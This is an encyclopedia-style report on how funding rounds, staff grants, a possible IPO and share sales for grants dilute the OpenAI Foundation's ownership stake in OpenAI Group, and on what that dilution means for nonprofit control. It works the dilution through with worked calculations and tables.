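# Dilution of the OpenAI Foundation's stake and its effect on nonprofit control

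## What the OpenAI Foundation owns and what it controls

The OpenAI Foundation is an American charity that controls OpenAI Group PBC, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT. Its founders incorporated it in Delaware in 2015 as OpenAI, Inc. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The charity had about $14 million on hand at the start of 2025. By the end of that year it held shares and rights to shares worth about $167 billion, more than the assets of any other charity in the country. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) relays these figures from the New York Times, which found them in a tax filing.

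Almost all of that fortune is in one company, OpenAI Group, and the Foundation's share of it is likely to shrink. O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* that OpenAI Group loses money. The company also needs enormous amounts of capital. The Foundation's percentage falls when the company raises capital by issuing new shares, and when the Foundation sells shares to pay for grants. The Foundation can largely keep formal control as its percentage falls, because its power over the board comes from a separate class of stock and not from the size of its investment. It is harder to say how much that formal control will matter in practice once the Foundation has little money invested in the company.

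OpenAI Group is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit corporation whose charter names a public benefit alongside the usual aim of making money. Delaware law requires its directors to balance that benefit, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the financial interests of stockholders. OpenAI's lawyers relied on this duty in OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) argued that the law permits a PBC to weigh wider interests but in practice requires it only to maximize profit. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) made the related point that only shareholders have recourse if a PBC grossly disregards its mission. PBC status by itself therefore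 does little to hold the company to its mission, and enforcement depends mostly on the Foundation's rights.

### The Foundation's three holdings

A share usually entitles its owner to part of any dividends and of the proceeds if someone buys the company. It usually also carries a vote, most importantly on who sits on the board of directors, which hires the chief executive. In a simple company, every share carries the same claim on value and the same vote, so the owner of 26% of the value casts 26% of the votes. But a company can create several classes of stock with different rights, so the owners of a small part of the value can hold most of the votes.

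OpenAI Group completed its recapitalization, a restructuring of the company, on 28 October 2025. The Foundation emerged with conventional stock, which rises and falls in value with other shareholders' stock. It also received a warrant, a contractual right to more shares if the share price passes a set level within 15 years. And it holds all of the Class N stock, which carries the right to appoint and remove the company's directors and to approve or block certain company actions.

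Only the Class N stock gives the Foundation control of the board. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), one of the two agreements that allowed the restructuring to go ahead, provides that the nonprofit keeps control "so long as" it holds that stock, in a clause that sets no minimum for the ordinary stake. Orson Aguilar and Catherine Bracy, two members of a coalition critical of the restructuring, wrote in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (2026) that the Foundation could sell its whole equity stake and still control the board. That is very nearly right, except that ordinary stockholders keep a limited power to remove directors by a two-thirds vote, and the Foundation's own ordinary shares help it resist such a vote.

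OpenAI's *Our structure* gives the ownership split at the closing. The Foundation held 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft, the largest outside investor, held roughly 27%, which Nolan (2025) valued at around $135 billion in *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring and grants Microsoft a 27% stake*. Current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. If every ordinary share has the same value, $130 billion for 26% implies about $500 billion for the whole company and about $235 billion for the employees and other investors.

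Even on the first day, the Foundation was not the largest ordinary stockholder and held far less than a majority. Its 26% ordinary stake never gave it the power to choose the board, so a fall to 20% or 15% does not take that power away. The fall can, however, weaken the Foundation's defense against other stockholders, reduce its income, and perhaps lower its standing.

### From capped profits to ordinary shares

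Under the previous structure, the nonprofit also combined a small stake with strong control, though on very different terms. OpenAI's board created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, having concluded that donations would never pay for the computing power it wanted. Investors and employees received rights to a share of the profits, up to a cap. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* puts the cap at 100 times the original holding, so someone who invested $1 million could receive at most $100 million. Everything above the caps would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit also had its own capped stake, received in 2019 in exchange for assets. OpenAI never published the size of that stake, but Reuters reported in 2023 that it was about 2% of the equity. The nonprofit's board had what Not For Private Gain calls management-level control. It was responsible for running the business,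 whereas today's Foundation mostly chooses the people who run it.

OpenAI came to regard this arrangement as an obstacle. Its lawyers told California that many potential investors had declined to join recent funding rounds because the company could not offer them familiar equity, and that those who did invest had done so on the condition that it change its structure. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan for a PBC to run and control the business. The nonprofit would hire staff and pursue charitable projects in health care, education and science, but its only power over the company would be that of a minority shareholder. Press reports put its proposed stake at about $30 billion, or between 9% and 19% of the company, depending on the valuation used.

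Two state attorneys general had a say in OpenAI's recapitalization. An attorney general is a state's chief legal officer and, in the United States, also polices charities. Kathy Jennings of Delaware had a say because OpenAI, Inc. is a Delaware nonprofit, and Delaware law makes her the representative of a nonprofit's beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies those beneficiaries as "all of humanity". Rob Bonta of California had a say because OpenAI operates and holds assets there. A California statute makes his office primarily responsible for protecting charitable assets in the state, including those of nonprofits incorporated elsewhere.

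Jennings opened a review in October 2024, after news of the planned conversion. Outside groups pressed for a harsher remedy than either official adopted. Eyes On OpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 California nonprofits, wanted the attorneys general to make OpenAI hand its assets to an independent charity, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). The coalition's model was Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer that moved assets into a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s and then gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations. In response to a similar petition, OpenAI's lawyers said that the health care cases rested on a statute specific to health facilities and that OpenAI was no longer proposing a conversion.

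On 5 May 2025 OpenAI's board reversed course and announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. Jennings attributed the reversal to "engagement and prompting" by herself and Bonta. OpenAI's lawyers credited the board's deliberation and its talks with civic leaders and with Jennings's and Bonta's offices. The order of events favors Jennings's account, since OpenAI had published its plan to give up control and withdrew it in the middle of her review. Negotiations continued until late October, when Bonta signed his memorandum and Jennings issued a statement of no objection. Together, these restructuring agreements contain 20 concessions. The Foundation kept its power over the company's board, and the company's directors must consider only the mission on questions of safety and security. The Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board can halt the release of a model.

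### Whether 26% was a fair price

In exchange for its new holdings, the nonprofit gave up its capped stake, its right to all profits above the caps, and its direct management of the business. Whether it received enough is still disputed.

Mowshowitz argues that the nonprofit lost more than $250 billion when OpenAI lifted the caps on investors' returns, and he thinks a loss above $500 billion is plausible. He starts from an estimate by the financial columnist Matt Levine that the old caps would have allowed investors about $272 billion in total. If OpenAI is worth $1 trillion or more, most of that value lies above the caps and used to belong to the nonprofit. Mowshowitz also argues that the need for new capital may explain why new investors had to receive uncapped shares, but not why OpenAI lifted the caps for investors whose money it already had. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that he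 quotes, wrote that the public had surrendered tens or hundreds of billions of dollars.

Levine's estimate also shows that the disagreement depends on how much OpenAI eventually pays out. The following calculation is this report's own. Suppose that investors collect their $272 billion first and the nonprofit receives everything after that, ignoring its small capped stake, the warrant, the timing of payments and any later share issues. If the company pays out $1 trillion over its life, the old right yields $728 billion and a 26% stake yields $260 billion. If it pays out $300 billion, the old right yields $28 billion and the 26% stake yields $78 billion. The two are equal at about $368 billion. Mowshowitz considers Levine's $272 billion figure too low. If the caps totaled $400 billion, for example, the two would be equal at about $540 billion. The old right was therefore a bet on enormous success,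 while the new stake pays something in almost every case. Taking OpenAI's own talk of AGI seriously implies that the old right was worth a great deal.

OpenAI defends the terms partly on timing. Bret Taylor, who chairs its board, wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) that the nonprofit now has a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives. A charity can pay for medical research this year by selling ordinary stock, but not with a claim on profits above a distant cap. OpenAI adds that the Foundation's directors approved the terms unanimously, with counsel from independent financial advisers, and that the warrant will give the Foundation more shares if the company does extremely well. The regulators' conduct also gives OpenAI some support, since Jennings named fair financial treatment of the nonprofit as one of her aims and hired the investment bank Moelis & Company to analyze the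 deal.

That support is limited. Jennings's announcement gives no figure for what the nonprofit surrendered. Bonta's memorandum lists the deal being "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" among the things he relied on, and he also relied on information from OpenAI. The unanimous vote is weak evidence too, because all but one of the Foundation's directors were also going to sit on the company's board. Aguilar and Bracy object that no independent appraiser confirmed the value, and warn that a court or regulator could still order the company to transfer more equity. No court has settled the matter. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued to undo the conversion, but a judge dismissed the case in May 2026 after a jury found that he had filed too late.

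Not For Private Gain took the most careful position in 2025. It would welcome the deal if the 26% and the warrant together came close to the expected value of the old rights, and would otherwise consider it a loss for the public. It could not determine which was true because OpenAI had not disclosed the full terms of the warrant or the details of the caps. If OpenAI has even a moderate chance of the success it predicts, then on the published evidence the nonprofit probably gave up more than it received, but nobody outside the negotiations can reliably estimate the difference.

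The exchange also changed how new investors affect the Foundation. Under the old structure, each new investor added a capped claim that had to be paid before the Foundation received its surplus. Now each new share the company issues reduces the Foundation's percentage stake in the whole company.

### New shares and sold shares

A small invented company makes the mechanics plain. It has 100 shares, each worth $10, and a charity owns 26 of them.

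Suppose the company creates 30 new shares and sells them to an investor for $300. This is called a primary issuance because the company issues the shares and receives the money. There are now 130 shares, so the charity's 26 shares fall from 26% of the total to 20%. This fall is called dilution, and it reduces every other existing holder's percentage in the same proportion. The company was worth $1,000 before the sale, so it is worth $1,300 immediately afterward, including the new cash. This $1,300 is the post-money valuation. The investor's share is the new money divided by the post-money valuation, $300 / $1,300, or about 23%.

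If the charity instead sells 6 of its own shares for $60, this is a secondary sale rather than dilution, because the shares already existed and the money goes to the charity. The charity again ends up with 20%, but the only other holder whose percentage changes is the buyer.

| | Charity's shares | All shares | Charity's percentage | Value of its shares | Cash it receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
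| At the start | 26 | 100 | 26% | $260 | none |
| After the company issues 30 shares | 26 | 130 | 20% | $260 | none |
| After the charity sells 6 shares instead | 20 | 100 | 20% | $200 | $60 |

Dilution costs the charity no money in this example, because the investor paid the full $10 for each new share. If the company had sold the shares for less, or granted them to employees as pay without getting equal value in work, the charity's 26 shares would have lost some value. If the investor had paid $20 a share, the charity's shares would have been worth $520, but its percentage would still have dropped to 20%.

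## How new shares reduce the Foundation's percentage

How far a primary issuance lowers the Foundation's percentage depends on two numbers, and companies usually announce both when they raise money:

new percentage = old percentage × (1 − new money / post-money valuation)

The fraction is the new investors' portion of the company. In the invented company it was 23%, so the charity kept 77% of its 26% stake, or 20% of the company. Some companies instead announce a pre-money valuation, which is the value just before the new cash arrives. Adding the new money to it gives the post-money valuation.

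Successive rounds multiply. Two rounds that each sell 10% of the company take a 26% stake to 23.4% and then to about 21.1%.

OpenAI does not appear to have published an updated percentage for the Foundation since the recapitalization. Unless a source is named, the percentages below are calculations from the announced terms of each round. They assume that the Foundation has sold no shares and received none from its warrant.

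### The $122 billion round of March 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI began its first big sale of shares after the recapitalization. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of new investment at a pre-money valuation of $730 billion, with $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank. More investors joined before the round closed on 31 March, when OpenAI (2026) put the total at $122 billion in "committed capital" and the post-money valuation at $852 billion.

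The new investors' portion is $122 billion / $852 billion, or 14.3%. The Foundation keeps 85.7% of its 26%, which leaves it with about 22.3%.

SoftBank does publish its percentage, so its figures can be used to check the method. SoftBank's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025) gave its stake as approximately 11% at the end of December 2025. The March round dilutes 11% to 9.4%, and SoftBank's own $30 billion of new shares adds 3.5 points, for a total of about 13%. Japan IR (2026), summarizing a disclosure SoftBank made in early March, also gives approximately 13%. The round stood at $110 billion at the time, but the smaller total barely changes the result. The formula therefore works for a large holder in the same company and round, although SoftBank's rounded figures could hide an error of half a point.

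### The round that was still open in December 2026

OpenAI returned to investors in September, seeking $30 billion at a $1.4 trillion valuation. Some objected to the price, and by late October the company had lowered it to $1.25 trillion, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*. OpenAI later cut its fundraising target to $20 billion, according to The News International's *OpenAI’s struggles come to the surface* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report of 1 December.

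Investors wired the first $11 billion on 6 November and could add up to $9 billion more, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026). 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) reproduced a social media post of 12 November that credited the $15 billion figure to CNBC. Almost three weeks later, the Financial Times still counted about $11 billion. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk*, the newspaper also reported that OpenAI had extended the window for investors to commit, and that one financial adviser said no wealthy client had shown interest. The $15 billion may include promises that had not yet turned into cash. The $11 billion figure is safer because it comes from the later report and matches the wire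 transfers.

So the round had not ended by early December. Its final size has little effect on the Foundation's percentage, because even $20 billion is only 1.6% of $1.25 trillion.

| Money raised in the round | New investors' portion | Foundation's percentage, starting from 22.3% |
|---|---|---|
| $11 billion | 0.9% | 22.1% |
| $15 billion | 1.2% | 22.0% |
| $20 billion | 1.6% | 21.9% |

The valuations from this round and the last one are not directly comparable, because March's $852 billion includes the new money and the $1.25 trillion excludes it, according to the CNBC reporting that Dina cites. Treating the $1.25 trillion as if it included the new money would change the Foundation's percentage by less than 0.01 percentage points. The valuation is better supported than the total raised. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Ongoing Raise Carries a Valuation Nearly 50% Above March* (2026) quotes the company's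 finance chief, Sarah Friar, as putting the valuation at almost one and a half times March's, and $1.25 trillion is 1.47 times $852 billion.

### How far off the estimate could be

The estimate of about 22% assumes that the 26% was a complete count in October 2025 and that the company has issued shares for all the money investors promised in March. The evidence supports the first assumption reasonably well but the second only in part.

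The Foundation's 26% is very likely a diluted figure, which means it counts both existing shares and shares the company has promised, such as those owed to employees who have not yet worked long enough to earn them. Microsoft's statement on the day of the recapitalization, reproduced by invest24, describes its own stake of roughly 27% as measured on a diluted basis "inclusive of all owners", with employees among them. That 27%, the Foundation's 26% and the remaining 47% add up to 100%, which suggests that all three were measured the same way. If the 26% counted only existing shares, it would fall as the company issued the promised ones, even without a new funding round.

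The October 2025 figures apparently counted SoftBank's shares before SoftBank had paid for them. In December 2025, SoftBank paid $22.5 billion that it had promised in March, in a round that valued OpenAI at $300 billion including the new money (Ghaffary, 2025, *OpenAI finalizes $40 billion funding at $300 billion value*). At that price, $22.5 billion buys about 7.5% of the company. If the October figures had left those shares out, Microsoft's 27% stake would have fallen to about 25% by the new year. But *What Microsoft’s 10-Q Says About OpenAI* (om.co, 2026) notes that Microsoft's filing for the quarter that ended on 31 March 2026 still listed the stake as approximately 27%.

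OpenAI's own valuation of the Foundation's stake suggests a somewhat lower percentage. In February it valued the stake at "over $180 billion", based on a company valuation of $730 billion. A 26% stake would have been worth $190 billion, and $180 billion is only 24.7%. OpenAI may simply have picked a round number that it was sure of. Or the stake may already have fallen toward 25% because the company had issued more shares to staff or to the owners of businesses it bought. If the stake was 24.7% in February, it would fall to 21.1% after the March round and to 20.8% if the current round raises the full $20 billion.

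The March round's effect on the Foundation's stake is less certain. Of Amazon's $50 billion, $35 billion depends on OpenAI either going public or reaching a technological milestone, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). OpenAI had not gone public by early December. If Amazon has not paid the $35 billion and OpenAI has issued no shares for it, the round raised $87 billion, and the Foundation's stake fell to 23.2% rather than 22.3%.

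SoftBank is paying its $30 billion in three equal parts. SoftBank's *Execution of Follow-on Investment (First Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026) records the first payment on 1 April, the day after the round closed. The second followed on 1 July, when SoftBank still planned to make the third on 1 October, according to its *Execution of Follow-on Investment (Second Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026). SoftBank's *Early Repayment of Bridge Loans* (2026) shows that by September the company had drawn $30 billion on a loan taken out mainly for these investments, so the financing looked secure. Even without the third payment, the Foundation's percentage would be only about 0.3 points higher.

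Given these uncertainties, the Foundation's current stake is somewhere between 21% and 23%. The low figure applies if the stake had already fallen to 24.7% by February, and the high figure excludes Amazon's conditional investment. A reasonable single estimate is 22%, though it does not account for any large share grants since February.

### Why articles still say 26%

Many articles from mid-2026, and some later ones, still put the Foundation's stake at 26%. That figure was correct at the recapitalization, and journalists looking for an official number find no newer one.

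Microsoft's filing gave its October stake of 27% for a quarter that ended the day the March round closed, before SoftBank had paid its first $10 billion. A reader who saw that figure in May could easily conclude that the Foundation still held 26%. Conditional and staged payments add to the confusion because the Foundation's percentage did not drop on a single date.

Even so, 26% is not a usable figure for the Foundation's stake at the end of 2026. It could be right only if the company had issued almost no shares for the March round, but SoftBank alone had paid $20 billion toward that round by July.

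### Shares for staff, acquisitions and a government

Funding rounds are the most visible source of new shares because companies announce them. OpenAI Group can also issue shares without selling them to investors.

Employees receive part of their pay in stock. Faisal reports an operating loss of about $13.5 billion for the third quarter of 2026 that includes the cost of this stock, but gives no separate figure for it. The effect on the Foundation depends on which shares the company included in its October count. Companies commonly set aside a pool of shares for future grants. If the count included the whole pool, grants from it do not reduce the 26% further, and dilution resumes only when the company enlarges the pool. If the count included only shares already promised to particular people, each new grant dilutes the Foundation's stake. At the current stake, granting staff new shares equal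 to 1% of the company lowers the Foundation's stake by about 0.22 points. If the company were worth $1.25 trillion and granted $15 billion of new stock in a year, the Foundation's percentage would fall by about 0.26 points, which is more than it fell from November's $11 billion.

Employees also sell shares to outside investors from time to time. Those are secondary sales, and they leave the Foundation's percentage alone.

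Acquisitions paid for in stock dilute the Foundation as a funding round does, except that OpenAI receives a business instead of cash. In May 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy io, a hardware company co-founded by the designer Jony Ive, for about $6.5 billion in stock. Because this preceded the recapitalization, the Foundation's 26% should already reflect it. A purchase of the same size at today's valuation would increase the number of shares by about 0.5% and lower the Foundation's stake by about 0.1 percentage points. Only a very large acquisition, or a long series of them, would dilute the Foundation as much as the March round.

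A government stake could have a larger effect, depending on where the shares come from. Discussions in July 2026 of a 5% government holding in OpenAI did not settle that question. Suppose the Foundation starts at 21.9%. Its stake would fall to 20.8% if the company issued new shares until the government owned 5%, or if all existing holders gave up shares in proportion to their holdings. It would fall to 16.9% if the Foundation alone supplied the shares, and stay at 21.9% if only other holders did.

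The effect on the value of the Foundation's holding depends on what the government pays for the new shares. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, 5% of the company is worth $62.5 billion. If the government paid that much, the Foundation's percentage would fall but its shares would keep their value. If the company gave the new shares away, the Foundation's holding would lose about $14 billion in value, unless the government's involvement made the company worth more.

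### Cash needs and the postponed public offering

How many shares the company issues in the future depends mostly on how much cash it needs. Dina reports that OpenAI told investors in February that it aimed to spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030. Deutscher cites a July report by The Information that put OpenAI's commitments for chips and data centers at more than $665 billion. The same outlet reported in December that OpenAI was on track to use up $45 billion of cash during 2026.

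OpenAI will not have to cover all of this by selling shares. It has told investors to expect revenue of $105 billion in 2027, up from $35 billion in 2026, according to Faisal. It can also borrow, which creates no new shares unless the loan is converted into stock. In March it had an unused credit line of about $4.7 billion, but that is small compared with these annual needs.

If the company covered a $45 billion shortfall entirely with new shares at a post-money valuation of $1.25 trillion, it would have to sell new shares equal to 3.6% of the company, and the Foundation's stake would fall by about 0.8 percentage points. At half that valuation, raising the same amount would require selling 7.2%, and the Foundation's stake would fall by 1.6 points. A falling valuation therefore makes the Foundation's shares worth less and also dilutes its stake more, because the company must issue more new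 shares to raise the same cash.

OpenAI's largest remaining share sale will probably be its initial public offering (IPO), in which a company first sells shares to the general public. OpenAI filed confidentially for an IPO in June 2026 and at first expected to list its shares that year. In August, Dina writes, Friar told staff that OpenAI "will be a public company in 2027". Sam Altman, the chief executive, said in September that it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public". The Financial Times reported on 1 December that OpenAI planned to list in the first half of 2027. Two investors told the newspaper that the company might have to list at a valuation below $1.25 trillion unless sentiment toward AI improved.

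Faisal writes that OpenAI's rival Anthropic raised more than $100 billion in its November offering at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, below the $2 trillion investors had first expected. If OpenAI raised $100 billion at a post-money valuation of $1.25 trillion, it would sell 8% of the company, and the Foundation's stake would fall from 21.9% to 20.2%. At a valuation of $1 trillion, it would sell 10%, and the Foundation's stake would fall to 19.7%.

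Offerings often combine new shares with shares that existing holders sell, and only the new ones dilute. If existing holders supplied half the shares in a $100 billion offering, the Foundation's percentage would fall half as much as if all the shares were new, provided the Foundation sold none of its own. Going public is also one of the conditions for Amazon's remaining $35 billion investment, so the listing would trigger a separate issue of shares. If today's count excludes that investment, those shares would lower the Foundation's stake from about 23% to about 22%, before any dilution from the public offering.

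### A smaller percentage of a larger value

The Foundation's percentage has fallen, but the value of its holding has more than doubled. New investors have paid more per share in each round, and the Foundation still has the same number of shares.

| | Foundation's percentage | Company's valuation | Value of the ordinary stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 26% | $500 billion | $130 billion |
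| March 2026, after the round | 22.3% | $852 billion | $190 billion |
| November 2026, if the round reaches $20 billion | 21.9% | $1.25 trillion | $274 billion |

The last row treats $1.25 trillion as the post-money valuation. If that figure excludes the new money, as CNBC reported, the stake is worth about $278 billion.

Microsoft's stake in OpenAI also rose in value as its percentage fell. In a filing, Microsoft reported $5.9 billion of net gains on OpenAI over nine months, most of it what accountants call a dilution gain. According to om.co, this happened because OpenAI's implied valuation had risen faster than Microsoft's percentage had fallen.

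For a charity that wants to pay for medical research, the dollar value of its stake matters more than the percentage. If OpenAI listed at $1 trillion, less than the valuation it is now seeking, a 21.9% stake would still be worth about $219 billion before any dilution in the offering. But the percentage also matters over the long run. If the company were one day worth $5 trillion, a 26% stake would be worth $200 billion more than a 22% stake. That difference would not necessarily all be a loss, because the company might never have reached $5 trillion without the capital it raised by selling those shares.

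The dollar figures also somewhat overstate the value of the Foundation's stake. A headline valuation applies the price that the newest investors paid to every share in the company, but at least some of those investors bought preferred stock, which has protections that the Foundation's conventional shares lack.

### Who gets paid first if the company does badly

Preferred stock usually carries a liquidation preference. If someone buys the company or it closes down, the holders can take back what they paid before ordinary stockholders receive anything. They can instead give up that right, convert their shares into ordinary ones and take their percentage of the proceeds, which is better when the company sells for a high price. SoftBank's $30 billion buys preferred shares, according to Japan IR. OpenAI has not published the full terms, so the figures below are illustrative. They assume that only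 the March investors have a preference, that they paid all $122 billion, that they can either reclaim exactly that amount or convert, and that the company has no debts.

| Price for the whole company | Foundation receives, without a preference | Foundation receives, with the preference |
|---|---|---|
| $852 billion | $190 billion | $190 billion |
| $400 billion | $89 billion | $72 billion |
| $200 billion | $45 billion | $20 billion |
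| $122 billion | $27 billion | nothing |

In a $400 billion sale, the March investors' 14.3% stake would be worth only $57 billion, so they would take back the $122 billion they invested instead. The Foundation would get 26% of the remaining $278 billion. This preference has no effect at prices of $852 billion or more, and it greatly reduces the Foundation's payout only when the price is very low. Earlier investors probably have preferences too, in which case the Foundation would receive even less at low prices.

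These payments are triggered only if someone buys the company or winds it up, so a lower valuation in a funding round would not be enough. An IPO normally removes the preference, because preferred shares in start-ups usually convert into ordinary shares when the company lists. The preference therefore matters most if OpenAI runs into trouble while it is still private.

A round at a lower price can reduce the Foundation's percentage in another way. Investors in start-ups often negotiate a clause that gives them extra ordinary shares on conversion if the company later sells stock for less than they paid. In the harshest version, a full ratchet, the investor's old price drops to the new one. If the March investors had such a clause and the company later sold shares at half their price, their share count would double. The Foundation's stake would fall from 22.3% to 19.5% before counting the shares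 sold in the new round. Milder versions, which adjust the price only partway, are far more common. Whether OpenAI's investors have any such protection is not public.

### No known right to keep up

An investor with a pre-emptive right can avoid dilution by buying enough of each new issue to keep its percentage. Under Delaware law, stockholders have this right only if the company's charter or a contract grants it. Nothing that OpenAI or the attorneys general have published gives the Foundation this right. A private stockholders' agreement could grant it, but OpenAI would have had good reason to mention that while defending the deal to regulators and critics.

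A right to buy new shares in proportion to its stake would probably be of little use to the Foundation. To stay at 26% through the March round, it would have had to buy 26% of the new shares, at a cost of about $32 billion. If the current round raises the full $20 billion, the Foundation would need another $5 billion. Its wealth consists almost entirely of OpenAI shares, so it could raise such sums only by borrowing or by selling some of those shares, which would reduce its stake. A right to receive more shares without paying the market price would help, and the warrant may provide that, but only if the share price rises far enough.

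### Where further issuance could take the stake

OpenAI's past funding rounds give an idea of how fast a stake can shrink. The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Closes $122B Raise at $852B Value as AI Capex Surge Accelerates* (2026) lists the earlier rounds: $6.6 billion at a post-money valuation of $157 billion in October 2024, and $40 billion at $300 billion in March 2025. New investors' portions were 4.2% and 13.3% in those rounds, and 14.3% in March 2026. Including the $11 billion of November, a holder who neither bought nor sold would have lost almost 30% of their original percentage in a little over two years, or about 15% a year. The comparison is rough because investors in the first two rounds bought rights under the old capped structure.

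That pace is unlikely to last. The current round sells less than 2% of the company, and a business with $105 billion of revenue would need less outside money relative to its size. A listed company that issued shares mainly to its staff might add 2% to its share count each year. A rate of 5% would fit a company that still raises capital regularly, and 10% would mean heavy fundraising had continued with only a modest slowdown. After a $100 billion offering, five more years at 15% would leave the Foundation with about 9%.

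The table starts with the Foundation at 21.92%, its stake if the current round reaches $20 billion and Amazon pays in full. It assumes a public offering at a post-money valuation of $1.25 trillion and counts only new shares. Each annual rate is the year's new shares as a percentage of all shares after they are issued. The table also assumes that the Foundation sells no shares and receives none from the warrant.

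| New shares sold in the public offering | Stake right after the offering | Five years later, at 2% a year | Five years later, at 5% a year | Five years later, at 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.9% | 19.8% | 17.0% | 12.9% |
| $50 billion | 21.0% | 19.0% | 16.3% | 12.4% |
| $100 billion | 20.2% | 18.2% | 15.6% | 11.9% |
| $200 billion | 18.4% | 16.6% | 14.2% | 10.9% |

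## Selling shares to pay for grants

The projections above assume that the Foundation never sells a share. It cannot keep every share and also give as much as it has promised, because almost everything it owns is OpenAI stock and grantees need cash. A foundation with a mixed portfolio could pay for grants partly with interest and dividends. OpenAI Group loses money and cannot afford to pay a dividend, so the Foundation has to sell shares, borrow, or get cash from the company in some other way.

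Cash from the company is unlikely to cover much of the Foundation's grantmaking. A dividend goes to every stockholder, so at a 21.9% stake the company would have to pay out about $4.6 billion for the Foundation to receive $1 billion. A donation would be cheaper because the other stockholders would get nothing, although each dollar donated would in effect reduce the value of the Foundation's own stake by 22 cents. Not For Private Gain (2026) points out that the restructuring agreements already oblige the company to supply the Foundation with staff and resources free of charge. That may cover salaries and offices, but it cannot plausibly cover tens of billions of dollars in grants while the company is using up $45 billion of cash in a single year.

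### Promises and payments so far

Until recently, the nonprofit gave away little. Beaty (2026), in *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*, reports that its expenses fell from $51 million in 2018, when it was still mainly a research laboratory, to $3.3 million in 2019, the year it set up the for-profit subsidiary. In 2024 it received $4,433 in donations and granted $7.6 million. In 2025 it awarded about $41 million to more than 200 organizations, according to the tax filing described by Slashdot.

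Almost all of the 2025 money appears to have gone to community nonprofits in a single $40.5 million round in December. Don Howard, who heads the James Irvine Foundation, a California grant maker, called it "an embarrassingly small amount of money" in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026).

The Foundation has promised far larger sums. In October 2025 it committed $25 billion to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", its name for preparing society for the problems that more capable AI will bring. It set no timetable, and OpenAI declined to give The Chronicle of Philanthropy one in January. In March 2026 Taylor set the first target with a date, writing in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that the Foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year. Some of that counts toward the $25 billion, and some goes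 to community programs and to helping workers and the economy adjust to AI. Inside Philanthropy puts the initial budget for the economic work at $250 million.

By early December the Foundation had approved $1 billion of grants in eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to Eastmoney's *OpenAI基金会据悉持有价值1670亿美元股份 跻身全美最大慈善机构之列* (2026). It has therefore met its March target early if approvals count, but has not yet met it if only payments count. At that pace of approvals, about $1.5 billion a year, it would need almost 17 years to commit $25 billion, even if every grant counted toward the total.

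### Where the cash came from

Neither the Foundation nor the company appears to have said publicly where the grant money came from or whether the Foundation has sold any shares. The Foundation's savings were too small to cover the spending. It had about $14 million at the start of 2025 and needed at least $27 million more that year, unless it delayed paying some of the year's grants. The 2026 payments are many times larger.

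Davidmanheim (2026), in *$1 billion is not enough*, wrote that the Foundation had "evidently" funded its first grants with its equity, but gave no evidence of a sale. The New York Times extracts on Slashdot do not mention a sale either. The money could have come from a donation by the company or a bank loan.

American charities report their proceeds from selling securities on their annual tax return, so the Foundation's full 2025 return should show whether it sold shares that year. The return for 2026, when the Foundation paid out the larger sums, may not appear until late 2027 if it follows the same schedule. OpenAI's IPO prospectus will probably come sooner, and it must disclose what the company's largest stockholders own and any sizable recent dealings the company has had with them.

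Whether the Foundation has sold shares to pay for grants makes little difference to the estimate of its current stake. If it raised $500 million this year by selling shares at the March valuation of $852 billion, it sold about 0.06% of OpenAI.

### Selling while the company is private

OpenAI's employees have sold their shares mostly through tender offers, in which the company or an investor it has approved offers to buy shares from existing holders at a set price. The company decides who may sell and how much. When SoftBank agreed to buy $1.6 billion of stock in late 2024, each eligible current employee could sell up to $10 million, while former employees could count on selling only $2 million, according to Fortune (2024). By October 2025 the cap was $30 million, and more than 600 people sold about $6.6 billion of stock, according to Negi's *OpenAI Tender Offer Explained*, which draws on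 Reuters and other coverage.

A cap of $30 million would make a tender offer useless to the Foundation, so OpenAI would have to exempt it. OpenAI would also have to find many more buyers. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) cites an estimate by The Information that OpenAI held at least eight share sales in the five years to June 2026, which brought its employees more than $9 billion. Another sale in August raised about $7 billion. Together these sales come to roughly $16 billion, well short of the $25 billion the Foundation has promised.

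OpenAI itself bought the shares in August, according to CTech's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain*. When a company buys back and cancels its own shares, every remaining holder's percentage rises. At the sale's $852 billion valuation, cancelling $7 billion of shares would have raised the Foundation's stake by almost 0.2 percentage points. The Foundation would lose that gain if OpenAI granted the same number of shares to staff again.

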